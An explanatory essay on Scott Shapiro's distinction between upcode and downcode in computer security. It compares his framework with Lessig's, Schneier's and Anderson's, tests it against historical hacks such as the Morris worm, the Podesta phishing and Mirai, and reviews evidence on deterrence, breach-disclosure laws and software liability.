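# Scott J. Shapiro's distinction between upcode and downcode in computer security

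## What are upcode and downcode?

Downcode is the technical code that computers run. Upcode is whatever guides the people who write, use and attack that code, including laws, company policies, social norms, incentives and habits. The American legal scholar and philosopher Scott J. Shapiro introduced both terms in *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* (2023), a history of hacking told through five famous attacks. He argued that the flaws hackers exploit in downcode usually begin as flaws in upcode.

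Shapiro teaches law and philosophy at Yale, where he is founding director of the CyberSecurity Lab. He studied computer science at Columbia and ran a small database company, but gave up computing in the early 1990s. He came back to it almost three decades later, when a book on the history of war left him with questions about cyberwar. By then he no longer understood the field, and he set out to learn why the internet is still so insecure, how hackers do what they do, and what anyone can do about it. With a research assistant, he read thousands of lines of malicious code. He concluded that he also had to study the norms hackers share, the quirks of the human mind, and the incentives of the software market.

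### Below and above the fingertips

Shapiro names the two kinds of code by their position relative to a typist's fingertips. Downcode is the code below the fingertips, which computers run. It ranges from the microcode inside chips, through printer drivers and operating systems such as Windows or Linux, to applications, websites and network protocols. Upcode is the code above the fingertips, which humans run. Shapiro includes in it law, corporate policy, professional ethics, a website's terms of service, religious ritual, personal morality and the typist's own mental processes.

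A Java application and the microcode in a processor are both downcode. The prefixes "up" and "down" are unrelated to the distinction between high-level and low-level programming languages.

Upcode and downcode also usually bind people in different ways. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) separates regulative norms, which permit or forbid something people could do anyway, from constitutive norms, which define what it is possible to do. A company rule against sharing passwords is regulative, since an employee can break it and take the punishment. A login page is constitutive, because the act of logging in to that system did not exist until someone programmed the page.

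### How upcode shapes downcode

Shapiro's main claim about the two layers is that upcode shapes downcode, because upcode shapes what people do and downcode is a product of what people do. His example is Windows 10, which has 50 million lines of code. Programmers went to work for Microsoft because the job carried prestige (a social norm), wrote what their managers told them to write (corporate policy), and drew salaries because the law let Microsoft own and earn money from the code (legal rules). They also had personal motives for coming to the office each day, and human psychology made them able to follow a plan.

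The same chain can produce a flaw. Suppose a firm pays its programmers a bonus for releasing a product by the end of the quarter and nothing for testing it. A programmer with one afternoon left can either finish a feature that the sales staff promised or write a check that rejects any input too long for its allotted memory. Because of the bonus, the programmer finishes the feature, and the product ships without the check. An attacker who sends an overlong input may then be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions. Engineers would call the missing check a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend, and would locate it in the downcode. On Shapiro's account, the bonus is an earlier flaw, in the upcode.

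Shapiro's historical case is UNIX, the operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began at Bell Labs in 1969. Ten years later, Ritchie admitted that nobody had developed it with security seriously in mind. He and Thompson valued convenience and were writing for researchers who wanted to share resources. Some of the security holes in UNIX were programming errors, and others arose because the system gave users more privileges than they strictly needed. The extra privileges came directly from the research community's values. The errors are a harder case for Shapiro because programmers can make mistakes whatever their norms, although a norm may explain why nobody looked for the errors.

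Upcode also supplies data that downcode depends on, as Shapiro pointed out to the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape*. An organisation's policies, for example, determine who may have which passwords. If the IT department gives an employee's credentials to a stranger who asks for them, the software will work as its makers intended and let the stranger in, however good the operating system and encryption are.

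The two-step argument is sound, but it applies equally to bridges, cakes and everything else people make, because any defect in them can be traced to something that guides people. The further claim that upcode is the best place to intervene needs separate evidence.

### Metacode

In Shapiro's view, hackers exploit not only upcode and downcode but also metacode, his term for the principles that make computation possible. He credits their discovery to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who published "On Computable Numbers" in 1936. Shapiro's account of hacking relies mainly on two of these principles.

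One is duality, which means that the same string of ones and zeros can represent either code, which consists of instructions, or data, the material those instructions act on. Duality allows a single laptop to run any number of programs. Its owner loads a new program as another string of digits, whereas the women who programmed the ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, had to change the hardware for each new task. Duality also allows an attacker to send code to a machine that expects data, as with the overlong input.

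The other principle is that computation is physical. Every calculation requires something to happen in a circuit, or in the visual cortex. Physical events leave traces. A phone shifts slightly with each key its owner presses, for example, so an attacker who can read its motion sensor may be able to work out the passcode. Physical events also use time and energy, and in his summary of *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, Shapiro extends the principle from machines to minds. A brain that has to economise takes shortcuts, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called heuristics, and these sometimes mislead. Phishing, the practice of tricking people into giving up passwords or access by posing as someone they trust, exploits these shortcuts. An email that looks as if it came from the bank usually did, and investigating every message would leave little time for anything else.

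Nobody can patch metacode. A vendor can repair a particular program that mistakes data for code, but removing duality would mean giving up the general-purpose computer. The argument about minds is looser, because physical limits explain why people need shortcuts but not which ones they use. A hacker or defender still needs psychology to learn that.

### How much does upcode include?

Shapiro has defined upcode more broadly on some occasions than on others. The narrowest definition appears in Tanium's *Best New (Cyber) Read*, an interview for a security company's magazine, where upcode is the set of rules that human beings create and that affect human behaviour. In Jenn Marshall's *Author Scott J. Shapiro explains the role of ‘upcode’ in famous hacks*, it includes habits as well as rules. In Nabiha Syed's *Living in a World of Cyber Threats and God Bots*, it is "everything that guides behavior",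 including beliefs. Shapiro's book has the broadest definition, which ranges from the inner operations of the brain to the political and institutional forces around it. Even within the Tanium interview, Shapiro defines upcode as man-made rules and a few sentences later speaks of psychological vulnerabilities in it. Some readers define the term narrowly. In *cyber lions digital tigers fancy bears*, for example, the reviewer for Diplomatic Courier takes upcode to mean legal, regulatory and social structures.

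Rules, mental shortcuts and market pressures are different kinds of things. People can learn, obey, break or repeal a rule. A mental shortcut is a disposition that nobody enacted and nobody can violate. A market pressure results from many people's choices, and no single person created it.

Shapiro's broad definition of upcode lets him use one framework for both the victim of a phishing email and a badly drafted statute, which security engineers and lawyers would otherwise study separately. He told Syed that many kinds of upcode mean many places to intervene. A company whose staff keep falling for phishing emails can train them, change its policy on who may ask for a password, or lobby for a different law. A review limited to downcode would find none of these options.

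Defining upcode broadly makes the central claim hard to test. If upcode is everything that guides people, then "insecurity comes from upcode" is close to "insecurity comes from people", and it is difficult to imagine a software flaw that would count against it. With the narrow definition, we can check whether changing a rule leads to fewer flaws. The broad definition also hides a difference in remedies. A legislature can repeal a statute, but the most it can do about a heuristic is push companies towards designs that allow for it, and much of that design will be downcode.

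Shapiro places psychology in two of his categories. He told Carroll that upcode includes a person's psychology, but his summary of the book describes phishing as an attack on "mental metacode vulnerabilities". The two statements are compatible if metacode includes only the general constraint that any physical mind must economise, and upcode includes the particular shortcuts that human minds take. The same relation holds between duality, which is a principle of all computing, and the missing length check, which is a fault in one program.

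### Lessig's regulators and Schneier's pressures

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig set computer code beside laws and norms before Shapiro did. Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) names four regulators of behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. In cyberspace, the architecture is code. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) uses the example of pornography. Offline, laws ban its sale to children, norms lead people to shun those who sell it to them, and it costs money that children may not have. Software and hardware make the online setting different, and Lessig's main question is how regulation should accommodate that difference.

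The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote *Liars and Outliers* (2012) for a different purpose, to explain how societies create and preserve trust. *Why Doesn't Society Just Fall Apart?*, a review of the book, describes four pressures. Moral pressure works best in small groups, reputational pressure in small and mid-sized ones, and institutional pressure, meaning formal rules and laws, in large ones. The fourth is security systems, such as door locks and fraud detection.

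Jim Lippard, a developer of the Multics operating system in the 1980s, sorted both schemes into Shapiro's two layers in a *Book Review* (June 2026). The table follows his sorting.

| Author | What the author wants to explain | Counts as upcode | Counts as downcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | Why computers are insecure | Whatever guides people | Technical computer code |
| Lessig | What regulates people in cyberspace | Law, social norms, markets | Code |
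| Schneier | How societies induce cooperation | Moral, reputational and institutional pressure; security systems that consist of policies and practices | Security systems that consist of software |

Lessig's terms match Shapiro's only roughly. Lessig's "code" includes hardware, which is not downcode in Shapiro's sense, and a door lock is neither software nor a rule, so it fits neither of Shapiro's categories.

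Lippard considers the upcode and downcode framework "essentially a simplified version" of Lessig's, and too simplistic to explain why the internet is insecure or what to do about it. This criticism has some merit. A court could make the firm with the release bonus pay for the harm its product causes, customers could refuse to buy, or programmers elsewhere could look down on anyone who ships untested work. Lessig would file these under law, markets and norms. In Shapiro's vocabulary, all three are changes to upcode, even though they require different people to act and fail for different reasons.

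The best reply is that Lessig and Shapiro ask different questions. Lessig starts from a person, called the "pathetic dot" in a passage from *Code* that *What things regulate?* quotes, and asks what constrains that person. Code is one of the constraints. Shapiro starts from a piece of insecure software and asks what led people to write it that way. Code is therefore a cause in Lessig's scheme and an effect in Shapiro's, which gives Shapiro a good reason to separate code from everything that influences the people who write it. The two approaches are compatible, and *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* contains both ideas, that designers acquire the power to set norms for users through the systems they build and that the code itself results from the norms and practices of its writers.

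This answers the suggestion that Shapiro has only repeated Lessig with fewer categories. It responds less well to the complaint that two layers are too few, because anyone investigating what produces bad code has even more need to distinguish laws from markets. Shapiro partly addresses that complaint in the interview with Marshall, where he describes an "upcode stack" of interlocking, hierarchical rules, by analogy with the layers of a software stack. His Windows example also sorts upcode into norms, policies, legal rules, morality and psychology. In the interview, though, he does not rank these categories or explain which prevails when, say, a manager's deadline conflicts with a programmer's professional ethics.

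The slogan "upcode shapes downcode" also describes influence in only one direction. Downcode can shape upcode too. For example, when a login page requires a new password every month, office workers may start keeping their passwords on sticky notes, and that habit is part of upcode. Shapiro acknowledges in the book that the layers interact all the time, so this is a disagreement about emphasis. It still matters to anyone who uses the distinction to find the source of a failure, because the software may have helped create the habit that led to it.

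Lessig's four categories are as open to dispute as Shapiro's two. *Regulation by Software* (2005) builds on Lessig but rejects his equation of software with physical architecture. It argues that software is a distinct kind of regulator because it works by rules, can be opaque to the people it affects, cannot be ignored, and can fail suddenly. Sudden failure matters most for security. A hole in a networked program may admit anyone with a connection, whereas a hole in a wall admits only people nearby, and this is a reason to give software its own category, as Shapiro does.

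## Why does Shapiro trace insecurity to upcode?

Films show hackers typing fast while zeros and ones run across the screen, and Shapiro thinks such scenes lead people to assume that hacking is a technical problem with technical solutions. His argument against that assumption has five steps:

1. People write downcode.
2. Those people, and the companies that employ them, respond to rules and incentives.
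3. The law puts little cost on a company that sells insecure software or loses its customers' data.
4. Insecure downcode is therefore what we should expect companies to produce.
5. Repairing a flaw after release comes too late, because the rules and incentives that led to it are still in place and will lead to more.

Much of Shapiro's argument depends on his claim that the law forces companies to do little about security. "Companies do only what they are forced to do," he told Syed in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a firm that misleads consumers about its security, but an insecure product exposes people's data even if the firm described it honestly. Breaches have also become so common that they no longer ruin a company's reputation. Syed cites an IBM survey in which 57 per cent of breached organisations passed the costs on to consumers and 51 per cent increased their spending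 on security.

The second of those figures is a reason to soften the claim, since about half of the organisations did spend more. Shapiro's own remark that companies stepped up their security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is another, because he credits the change to norms rather than law. Weak law alone also doesn't make insecure software the expected product. If customers would pay more for secure products, companies would have a reason to make them whatever the law said.

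### The economics of security

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used an economist's example about used cars to explain why customers often don't pay more for software that has been checked carefully. Suppose that half the cars on sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, and that only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer $2,000, the average. At that price nobody sells a good car, buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers likewise can't see whether a firm checked its code, so they won't pay extra for checking, and a firm that spends a month on it earns nothing for the work.

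The firm may also lose the market. The first product to become popular attracts developers and users, who then find it hard to leave. In such markets, Anderson argued, it is rational for a company to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) wrote that Windows was insecure because Microsoft had to win over developers, and strict security would have made their work harder. He rejected the explanation that Microsoft's engineers were careless.

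Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. This puzzled Anderson until the economist Hal Varian suggested that it was a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. American banks had a motive to spend on whatever reduced fraud or settled disputes, and many put video cameras in their cash machines.

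This comparison supports Shapiro's argument better than any single hack could, because the banks were doing the same job under different rules. It also predates his book by decades. But the countries may have differed in other ways, and the banks were operating systems rather than writing software for sale. Anderson concluded, more modestly than Shapiro, that insecurity is "at least as much" due to perverse incentives as to technical shortcomings. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, make the general point that systems often fail because the organisations that defend them do not bear the full costs of failure. That claim is easier to test than Shapiro's because it concerns only incentives, which are one part of upcode.

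Anderson also gave a reason to be pessimistic about patching, though it has little to do with incentives. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing will find about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1 per cent of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably not among them. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which doesn't follow from its own assumptions, but the correct figures strengthen the point.)

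The calculation counts against repairing flaws one at a time, but not against all technical repair. Anderson noted that if half the security-critical bugs were of one type, a new compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) might remove them all. There is also evidence that ordinary patching does some good. Anderson's student Andy Ozment studied bug reports and concluded that software improved with age. "Too late" is too strong if it means that repairs don't help, but more plausible if it means that they leave the source of new flaws untouched.

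### Three hacks in two layers

*Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* tests the argument against five hacks. Three of them show how differently upcode and downcode can combine. In the other two, Shapiro links the viruses of a Bulgarian programmer known as Dark Avenger to a shortage of jobs for skilled engineers, and blames T-Mobile's careless policies for the theft of photographs from Paris Hilton's phone account.

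In 1988, Robert Morris Jr., a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, to see how many machines he could infect. He didn't intend to damage them, but the worm infected the same machines repeatedly, and the work of copying it made them crash. According to Shapiro, it affected 80 of 100 computers at Carnegie Mellon University and 200 of 300 at the University of Wisconsin. He points out in *Fancy Bear se va de phishing*, the Spanish edition of his book, that the worm could infect only VAX and Sun machines.

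The worm had four ways of breaking in. One exploited a missing length check in the program behind Finger, a UNIX service that worked like a telephone directory. Another used an intended feature of UNIX, which let users list "trusted hosts", machines from which they could reach their other accounts without typing a password. A worm on one machine could therefore move to the next. Trusted hosts fit Shapiro's argument well, because they put researchers' convenience ahead of security. The missing length check was an ordinary programming error and fits less well.

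The law also failed to guide Morris. Congress had made unauthorised access to government computers a federal crime in 1986, but Morris had no idea that he might be committing a crime when he released the worm. He worried that other programmers would be angry with him. He became the first person convicted under the 1986 act.

In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email that appeared to come from Google. It said that someone had his password and that he should change it. Shapiro told Carroll in *Scott Shapiro on the Technology and Philosophy of Hacking* that Podesta asked the campaign's IT support about the message, and someone there replied that it was "a legitimate email". The man who replied later said he had meant to write "not a legitimate email". Podesta followed the email's instructions and gave his password to Fancy Bear, a unit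 of Russian military intelligence, which took all his files. The Russians published a mass of stolen emails shortly before the election.

The Russians didn't need a bug in Google's software, because a password works for anyone who types it. The campaign had addressed this weakness in the downcode by requiring a second proof of identity for its own accounts, which combined technology with a policy of using it. The Russians couldn't get into those accounts at first, so they turned to personal accounts instead.

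Shapiro's upcode explanation is more persuasive about a related intrusion, into the network of the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body. After learning that Russian hackers were inside, the FBI took a year to get the committee to deal with them, and the committee took about six months to respond to the FBI. Shapiro argues that both acted rationally. International law, in his account, permits states to spy on one another, so the FBI saw one more Russian intrusion as routine. The committee was cautious because a call from an FBI agent could have been a trick: the FBI was investigating Clinton's private email server, and its agents are allowed to lie. Neither expected the Russians to break with the custom of keeping stolen intelligence quiet. These reasons explain the delay and the damage better than they explain how the hackers got in.

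In 2016, three young men built the Mirai botnet, a group of hijacked devices under an attacker's control, from internet-connected household devices such as security cameras and digital video recorders. The devices came with default passwords (Shapiro's examples are "123" and "admin"), which the makers printed in manuals that anyone could find through Google. Shapiro told Matt Davey of the software company 1Password, in an interview written up by Marshall, that in many cases the owner could not change the password or would have found it very hard to do so. Mirai flooded its targets with traffic, knocking offline the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs and the servers of Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Variants are still active, according to Sven Dietrich's 2025 review of Shapiro's book.

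Of the three cases, this one best supports Shapiro's view. The makers chose to ship known passwords, rather than mistyping something or overlooking an obscure error. They did so because, as Shapiro put it to Carroll, who is going to worry about the security of a toaster? Anderson, drawing on Varian, had described the underlying incentive fifteen years earlier. He wrote that computer users might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon. The owner of a hijacked camera may never notice a problem, and the attack's victim bought nothing from the camera's maker.

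### Origin, remedy and responsibility

The claim that insecurity is mainly an upcode problem can mean at least three things:

- **Origin:** most flaws begin in the rules, habits and incentives of the people around computers.
- **Remedy:** changing those rules, habits and incentives is the best way to make computers safer.
- **Responsibility:** the people who set the rules deserve more of the blame than the people who write or use the software.

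Shapiro tells Davey that there is "always some glitch" in the upcode that generates vulnerabilities in the downcode. This claim is nearly trivially true on his broadest definition of upcode, which counts any human slip as an upcode failure. If upcode means only rules and incentives, the claim explains the default passwords and the trusted hosts, but not the missing word. It explains the overflow in Finger only if we can show that different norms would have prevented it.

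A flaw that originated in upcode may still be best fixed in downcode. While the Morris worm was spreading, a friend of Morris posted an anonymous message advising system administrators to switch off the Finger program or correct its overflow, rebuild the mail program without its debugging feature, and switch off a third service. These were all changes to downcode. The worm had so congested the network that the message took two days to arrive. The values of the UNIX community may have been the deeper cause, but nobody could have changed them that night, and changing them would not have repaired the machines already in use.

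A policy can also remedy a flaw that begins in human fallibility. Tired programmers make mistakes under any rules, but a company can require a second person to read the code. Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier, argues by contrast that no amount of upcode will remove fallibility or gullibility, but that systems can constrain them. To find the best remedy, we have to compare what each option costs and how many attacks it prevents. Shapiro told Carroll that changing the rules is more efficient and cost-effective. That may be right, but the history of how flaws arise can't establish it. Anderson agreed with much of the diagnosis but expected that for every perverse incentive regulators removed, businesses and governments would probably create two more.

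Responsibility is a separate matter. Shapiro says that the FBI and the Democrats behaved rationally under the rules they had, and Anderson says much the same of software firms that ship early. If acting rationally under bad incentives is an excuse, it excuses the firms too, and we are left blaming legislators or nobody. The attackers also seem to share the blame, since Mirai's makers chose to build a weapon out of other people's cameras. The person who should pay need not be the person at fault. Varian proposed that network operators should bear the costs of flooding attacks that come from their networks. Those operators neither wrote the flawed software nor launched the attacks, but they can put pressure on the customers whose machines are taking part.

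### What five cases can show

Shapiro told Davey that he picked the five hacks because they interested him and had an element of mystery, and that he didn't want to draw too much from any patterns among them. That caution is justified, because a detailed case can show how a certain kind of upcode failure leads to a breach, but five chosen cases can't show that insecurity comes mainly from upcode. All five are also successful attacks. To learn whether bad incentives make breaches more likely, we would need to look at organisations with bad incentives that weren't breached and organisations with good incentives that were, which is roughly what Anderson's comparison of banks does.

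Shapiro's choice of cases may also favour human explanations over technical ones. James Voorhees, in a 2023 review of the book, regretted that none of its five hacks caused physical damage. He called Stuxnet, a computer worm, an obvious choice, and also mentioned NotPetya, which crippled the shipping company Maersk, and the attacks that cut off electricity to thousands of people in Ukraine. Huminski counts Stuxnet among the exquisitely designed hacks, in which technical skill plays a larger part. But he adds that most hacks are far less complex, so a more representative selection might still have included plenty of phishing.

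The conclusion a reader draws from the book's history of Multics can depend on where the story stops. Multics was a 1960s operating system whose designers, unlike those of UNIX, had security in mind from the start. Shapiro recounts that when the US Air Force tested it before buying, the testers needed thirty minutes to work out how to break in and two hours to write a program to do it. He then turns to the Bell Labs researchers who left the project and created UNIX, having learned "the lesson of Multics' failure".

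Lippard, the former Multics developer, corrects this account in his *Book Review*. He writes that the thirty minutes and two hours apply to someone with nine months' experience programming Multics and access to its source code. Bell Labs withdrew in March 1969, more than three years before the test began. The developers fixed the flaws the testers found, and the Air Force bought several Multics systems and ran them for decades. In 1985 Multics became the first operating system to earn a B2 security rating from the National Computer Security Center, a government body. Lippard worked on the project to obtain that rating, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the purchases and the rating are matters of record.

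Lippard's correction partly helps Shapiro's claim that upcode shapes downcode. In Shapiro's version, a team that cared about security produced a system that anyone could break into, which fits that claim poorly. In Lippard's version, designers who valued security, working for a customer that demanded it, eventually produced a system that met a strict standard. But they did so partly by repairing flaws after the system was in use, and Shapiro says that kind of work comes too late.

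## Can changing the rules do more than repairing the code?

If repairing a flaw after release comes too late, the alternative is to change what leads companies to release flawed software and people to attack it. In a 2023 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Shubha Ghosh lists the three parts of Shapiro's proposals on cybercrime as "pathways to cybercrime, payments for cybercrime, and penalties for vulnerable software".

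The penalties are meant to work through software liability, a software maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by its insecure products. If customers of the firm that pays a bonus for releasing on time could sue over the missing length check, skipping the check might cost the firm more than missing the deadline, and managers would have a reason to change the bonus. Shapiro told Tanium that companies would then direct their developers to code differently. He explained on IEEE Spectrum's podcast *Fixing the Future* that American courts currently award damages for negligence generally only where someone has suffered physical harm, and a hacked customer has usually lost only money or data. Shapiro also wants companies to pay for data breaches, rather than just offer their customers free credit monitoring.

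Shapiro's proposal on pathways is for the United States to follow Britain and the Netherlands in diverting teenage hackers towards legitimate security work. In his account, boys often come to hacking through gaming, starting with cheats and small hacks and moving on to serious crime. He told Carroll that mentoring and hacking competitions can give them the recognition they want from their peers. His model is the sentence that Mirai's three makers received, 2,500 hours of community service, which they spent helping the FBI catch other hackers. His proposal on payments is to regulate cryptocurrency internationally, so that criminals find it harder to collect their money.

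### Solutionism

Shapiro contrasts these measures with solutionism, a term he takes from the social critic Evgeny Morozov for the belief that we should solve social problems with technology. He mainly criticizes the security industry, which sells each "next-generation" firewall as if it would end cybercrime. A firewall does not change the incentives that led companies to write insecure software.

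Shapiro doesn't claim that better rules would end cybercrime either. He writes that perfect security is impossible, that attackers adapt to changes in upcode too, and that the aim is to slow the contest between attackers and defenders until the defenders are winning most of the time. He told IEEE Spectrum that there is almost nothing anyone can do about spying between states, because international practice accepts it. So he disagrees with the solutionists about how much each kind of change achieves, and at what cost.

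Ghosh raises a different objection, that liability sounds like a change in upcode but its ultimate target seems to be downcode. On this view, reforming upcode is perhaps only a way of identifying the repairs that downcode needs. Ghosh is right that the improvement happens in downcode, since a court judgment doesn't stop any attacks until a programmer adds the missing check. But programmers have known for decades how to check the length of an input, and liability would give the firm a reason to do it. Liability would help much less with a flaw that nobody knows how to find or fix.

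### Warnings, arrests and closures

Some of the best evidence on deterring young attackers comes from the market for booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Police believe the customers are largely minors, and some use booters to disconnect their opponents in online games.

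From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, which they counted with decoy machines that attackers tried to use. They assumed that attackers and victims often live in the same country. With each country's attacks indexed to 100 in June 2016, the trend line for 2017 had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1.

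The adverts only told people about an existing law, and changed neither the law nor any software. They cost a few thousand pounds, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). The case is good evidence for Shapiro's view that a small change in upcode can prevent attacks, although a comparison of two countries can't rule out another cause specific to Britain. It is weaker evidence that the effect lasts. Collier and colleagues called the reduction "clear and lasting", but their data show attacks on the UK growing again from August 2018, and Vu and colleagues write that the effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

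Collier and colleagues also modelled weekly attacks worldwide from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and for seasonal changes such as school holidays. They found five significant drops.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
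| Police seize Webstresser, a booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, and other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for drops first and then matched them to events, which makes a coincidence more likely than if they had named the events in advance. Several other sentencings had no visible effect, and the researchers concluded that court cases do not work consistently. The longest effect came after the owner of a private forum changed its policy following a phone call from an FBI agent. Dutch police also provoked retaliation when they led the action against Webstresser, and attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent.

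In a later police operation, in December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the largest booters. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

Shapiro's proposal on payments also has some support. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. But vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

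Neither research team followed teenagers through a mentoring scheme, so these studies don't test the fuller form of diversion that Shapiro recommends. The teams also didn't compare the cost of policing with the cost of technical protection, such as commercial services that filter out attack traffic before it reaches a website.

### Making companies admit to breaches

American states require companies to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal data, a milder measure than penalties for breaches. Legislators hoped that customers would then protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment.

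*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) examines identity theft reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted disclosure laws at different times, and 45 had them by the end of 2009, so the researchers could compare how reports changed in states with and without a law. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Since at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches, the reduction was at most about 2 per cent of all known identity theft.

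Romanosky and colleagues had good reason to study thefts rather than breaches, because a law that forces companies to report breaches will raise the number on record even if the true number falls. But their measure has weaknesses too. Many victims never file a report, and in one survey 56 per cent of victims didn't know how the thief had obtained their details.

Kesari (2024) examined the provisions of data breach notification laws separately, comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier figures were similar. According to the abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, basic disclosure to consumers had a small effect, whereas requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches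 raised reports by 4 per cent. People who receive more breach notices may be more likely to report a theft, so that increase need not mean more crime.

Brad Greenwood and a co-author are more pessimistic, having found no fall in breaches or in the later misuse of data. In George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024), Greenwood blames a "general numbness" among the public and argues that companies need an economic reward for acting or a penalty for not acting.

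These results fit Shapiro's view that companies no longer fear for their reputations. The stronger effect of notifying regulators also fits his view that companies respond to someone who can punish them. But Kesari found that giving victims the right to sue had only a small effect, which is a reason to doubt that liability would transform the industry. Kesari explains that victims struggle to show that they have standing to sue and have suffered damage a court will recognise. A liability law would therefore have to define which losses count, as well as who must pay for them.

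### What the law now requires

The default passwords that Mirai exploited are the simplest case for regulation. California's law on connected devices, in force since January 2020, requires manufacturers to include reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to over the internet meets the requirement if each unit has a unique password or makes the owner choose a new one before first use. Britain has banned universal default passwords since April 2024. Its law also requires manufacturers to say how long they will supply security updates, and allows fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

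Shapiro told Marshall's interviewer that the Californian law "essentially eliminated the problem" in the United States, because California's market is so large that manufacturers changed their products everywhere. The mechanism is plausible, but he offered no measurements. The law also does nothing about devices people had already bought, and he told Carroll that variants of Mirai were still causing significant problems around the world. Still, the law is a good example of what legislation can add, because manufacturers had little reason to act without it.

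The European Union has gone further with two laws adopted in 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all software and connected devices on sale in the EU. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable flaws, make the default settings secure, and provide security updates. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

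The new Product Liability Directive is closer to what Shapiro means by liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. Software counts as a product, and an injured person must prove that the product was defective but needn't prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a leak of private information by itself. Only individuals can claim, so Dyn, the company that Mirai knocked offline, would have had no claim under it against the makers of the cameras.

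The United States has no equivalent. In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed legislation that would stop software makers from using contracts to escape all liability, but would protect companies that followed secure practices. Shapiro told Syed this was "a major deal". Congress had not passed such a law when Biden left office in January 2025.

The case against liability is that it would slow innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues that software has been the main source of American growth for two decades partly because courts have left it alone, and that lawsuits could bring this growth to a "dramatic halt". It lists other technologies that are protected from lawsuits, including rocket launches and Covid vaccines. These examples show that protected industries can innovate, but they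 don't show that liability prevents innovation. Carmakers have faced liability for decades and still develop new cars. The argument is stronger for small firms, which can't afford a legal department, but a rule protecting companies that follow secure practices would reduce their risk.

In an interview with Langer (2025), *“Have a Good Bullshit Detector,” Advises Computer Security Expert Bruce Schneier*, Schneier proposed prison for top managers who fail to protect their networks. Like Shapiro, he considers the main problems economic and regulatory rather than technological.

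### Turing and the perfect checker

Shapiro also has a mathematical argument against solutionism. In the epilogue of his book, he sets out to prove that no program can find every flaw in every program, building on Turing's discovery that there are questions no computer can answer.

In a simple version of the proof, someone has written Checker, a program that reads any other program and always determines correctly whether it will let an intruder in. A hacker then writes Spoiler, a program that gives its own code to Checker and does the opposite of what Checker predicts. If Checker outputs "safe", Spoiler lets intruders in, and if Checker outputs "unsafe", Spoiler shuts down and lets nobody in. Checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The proof relies on duality, because Spoiler has to treat its own instructions as data.

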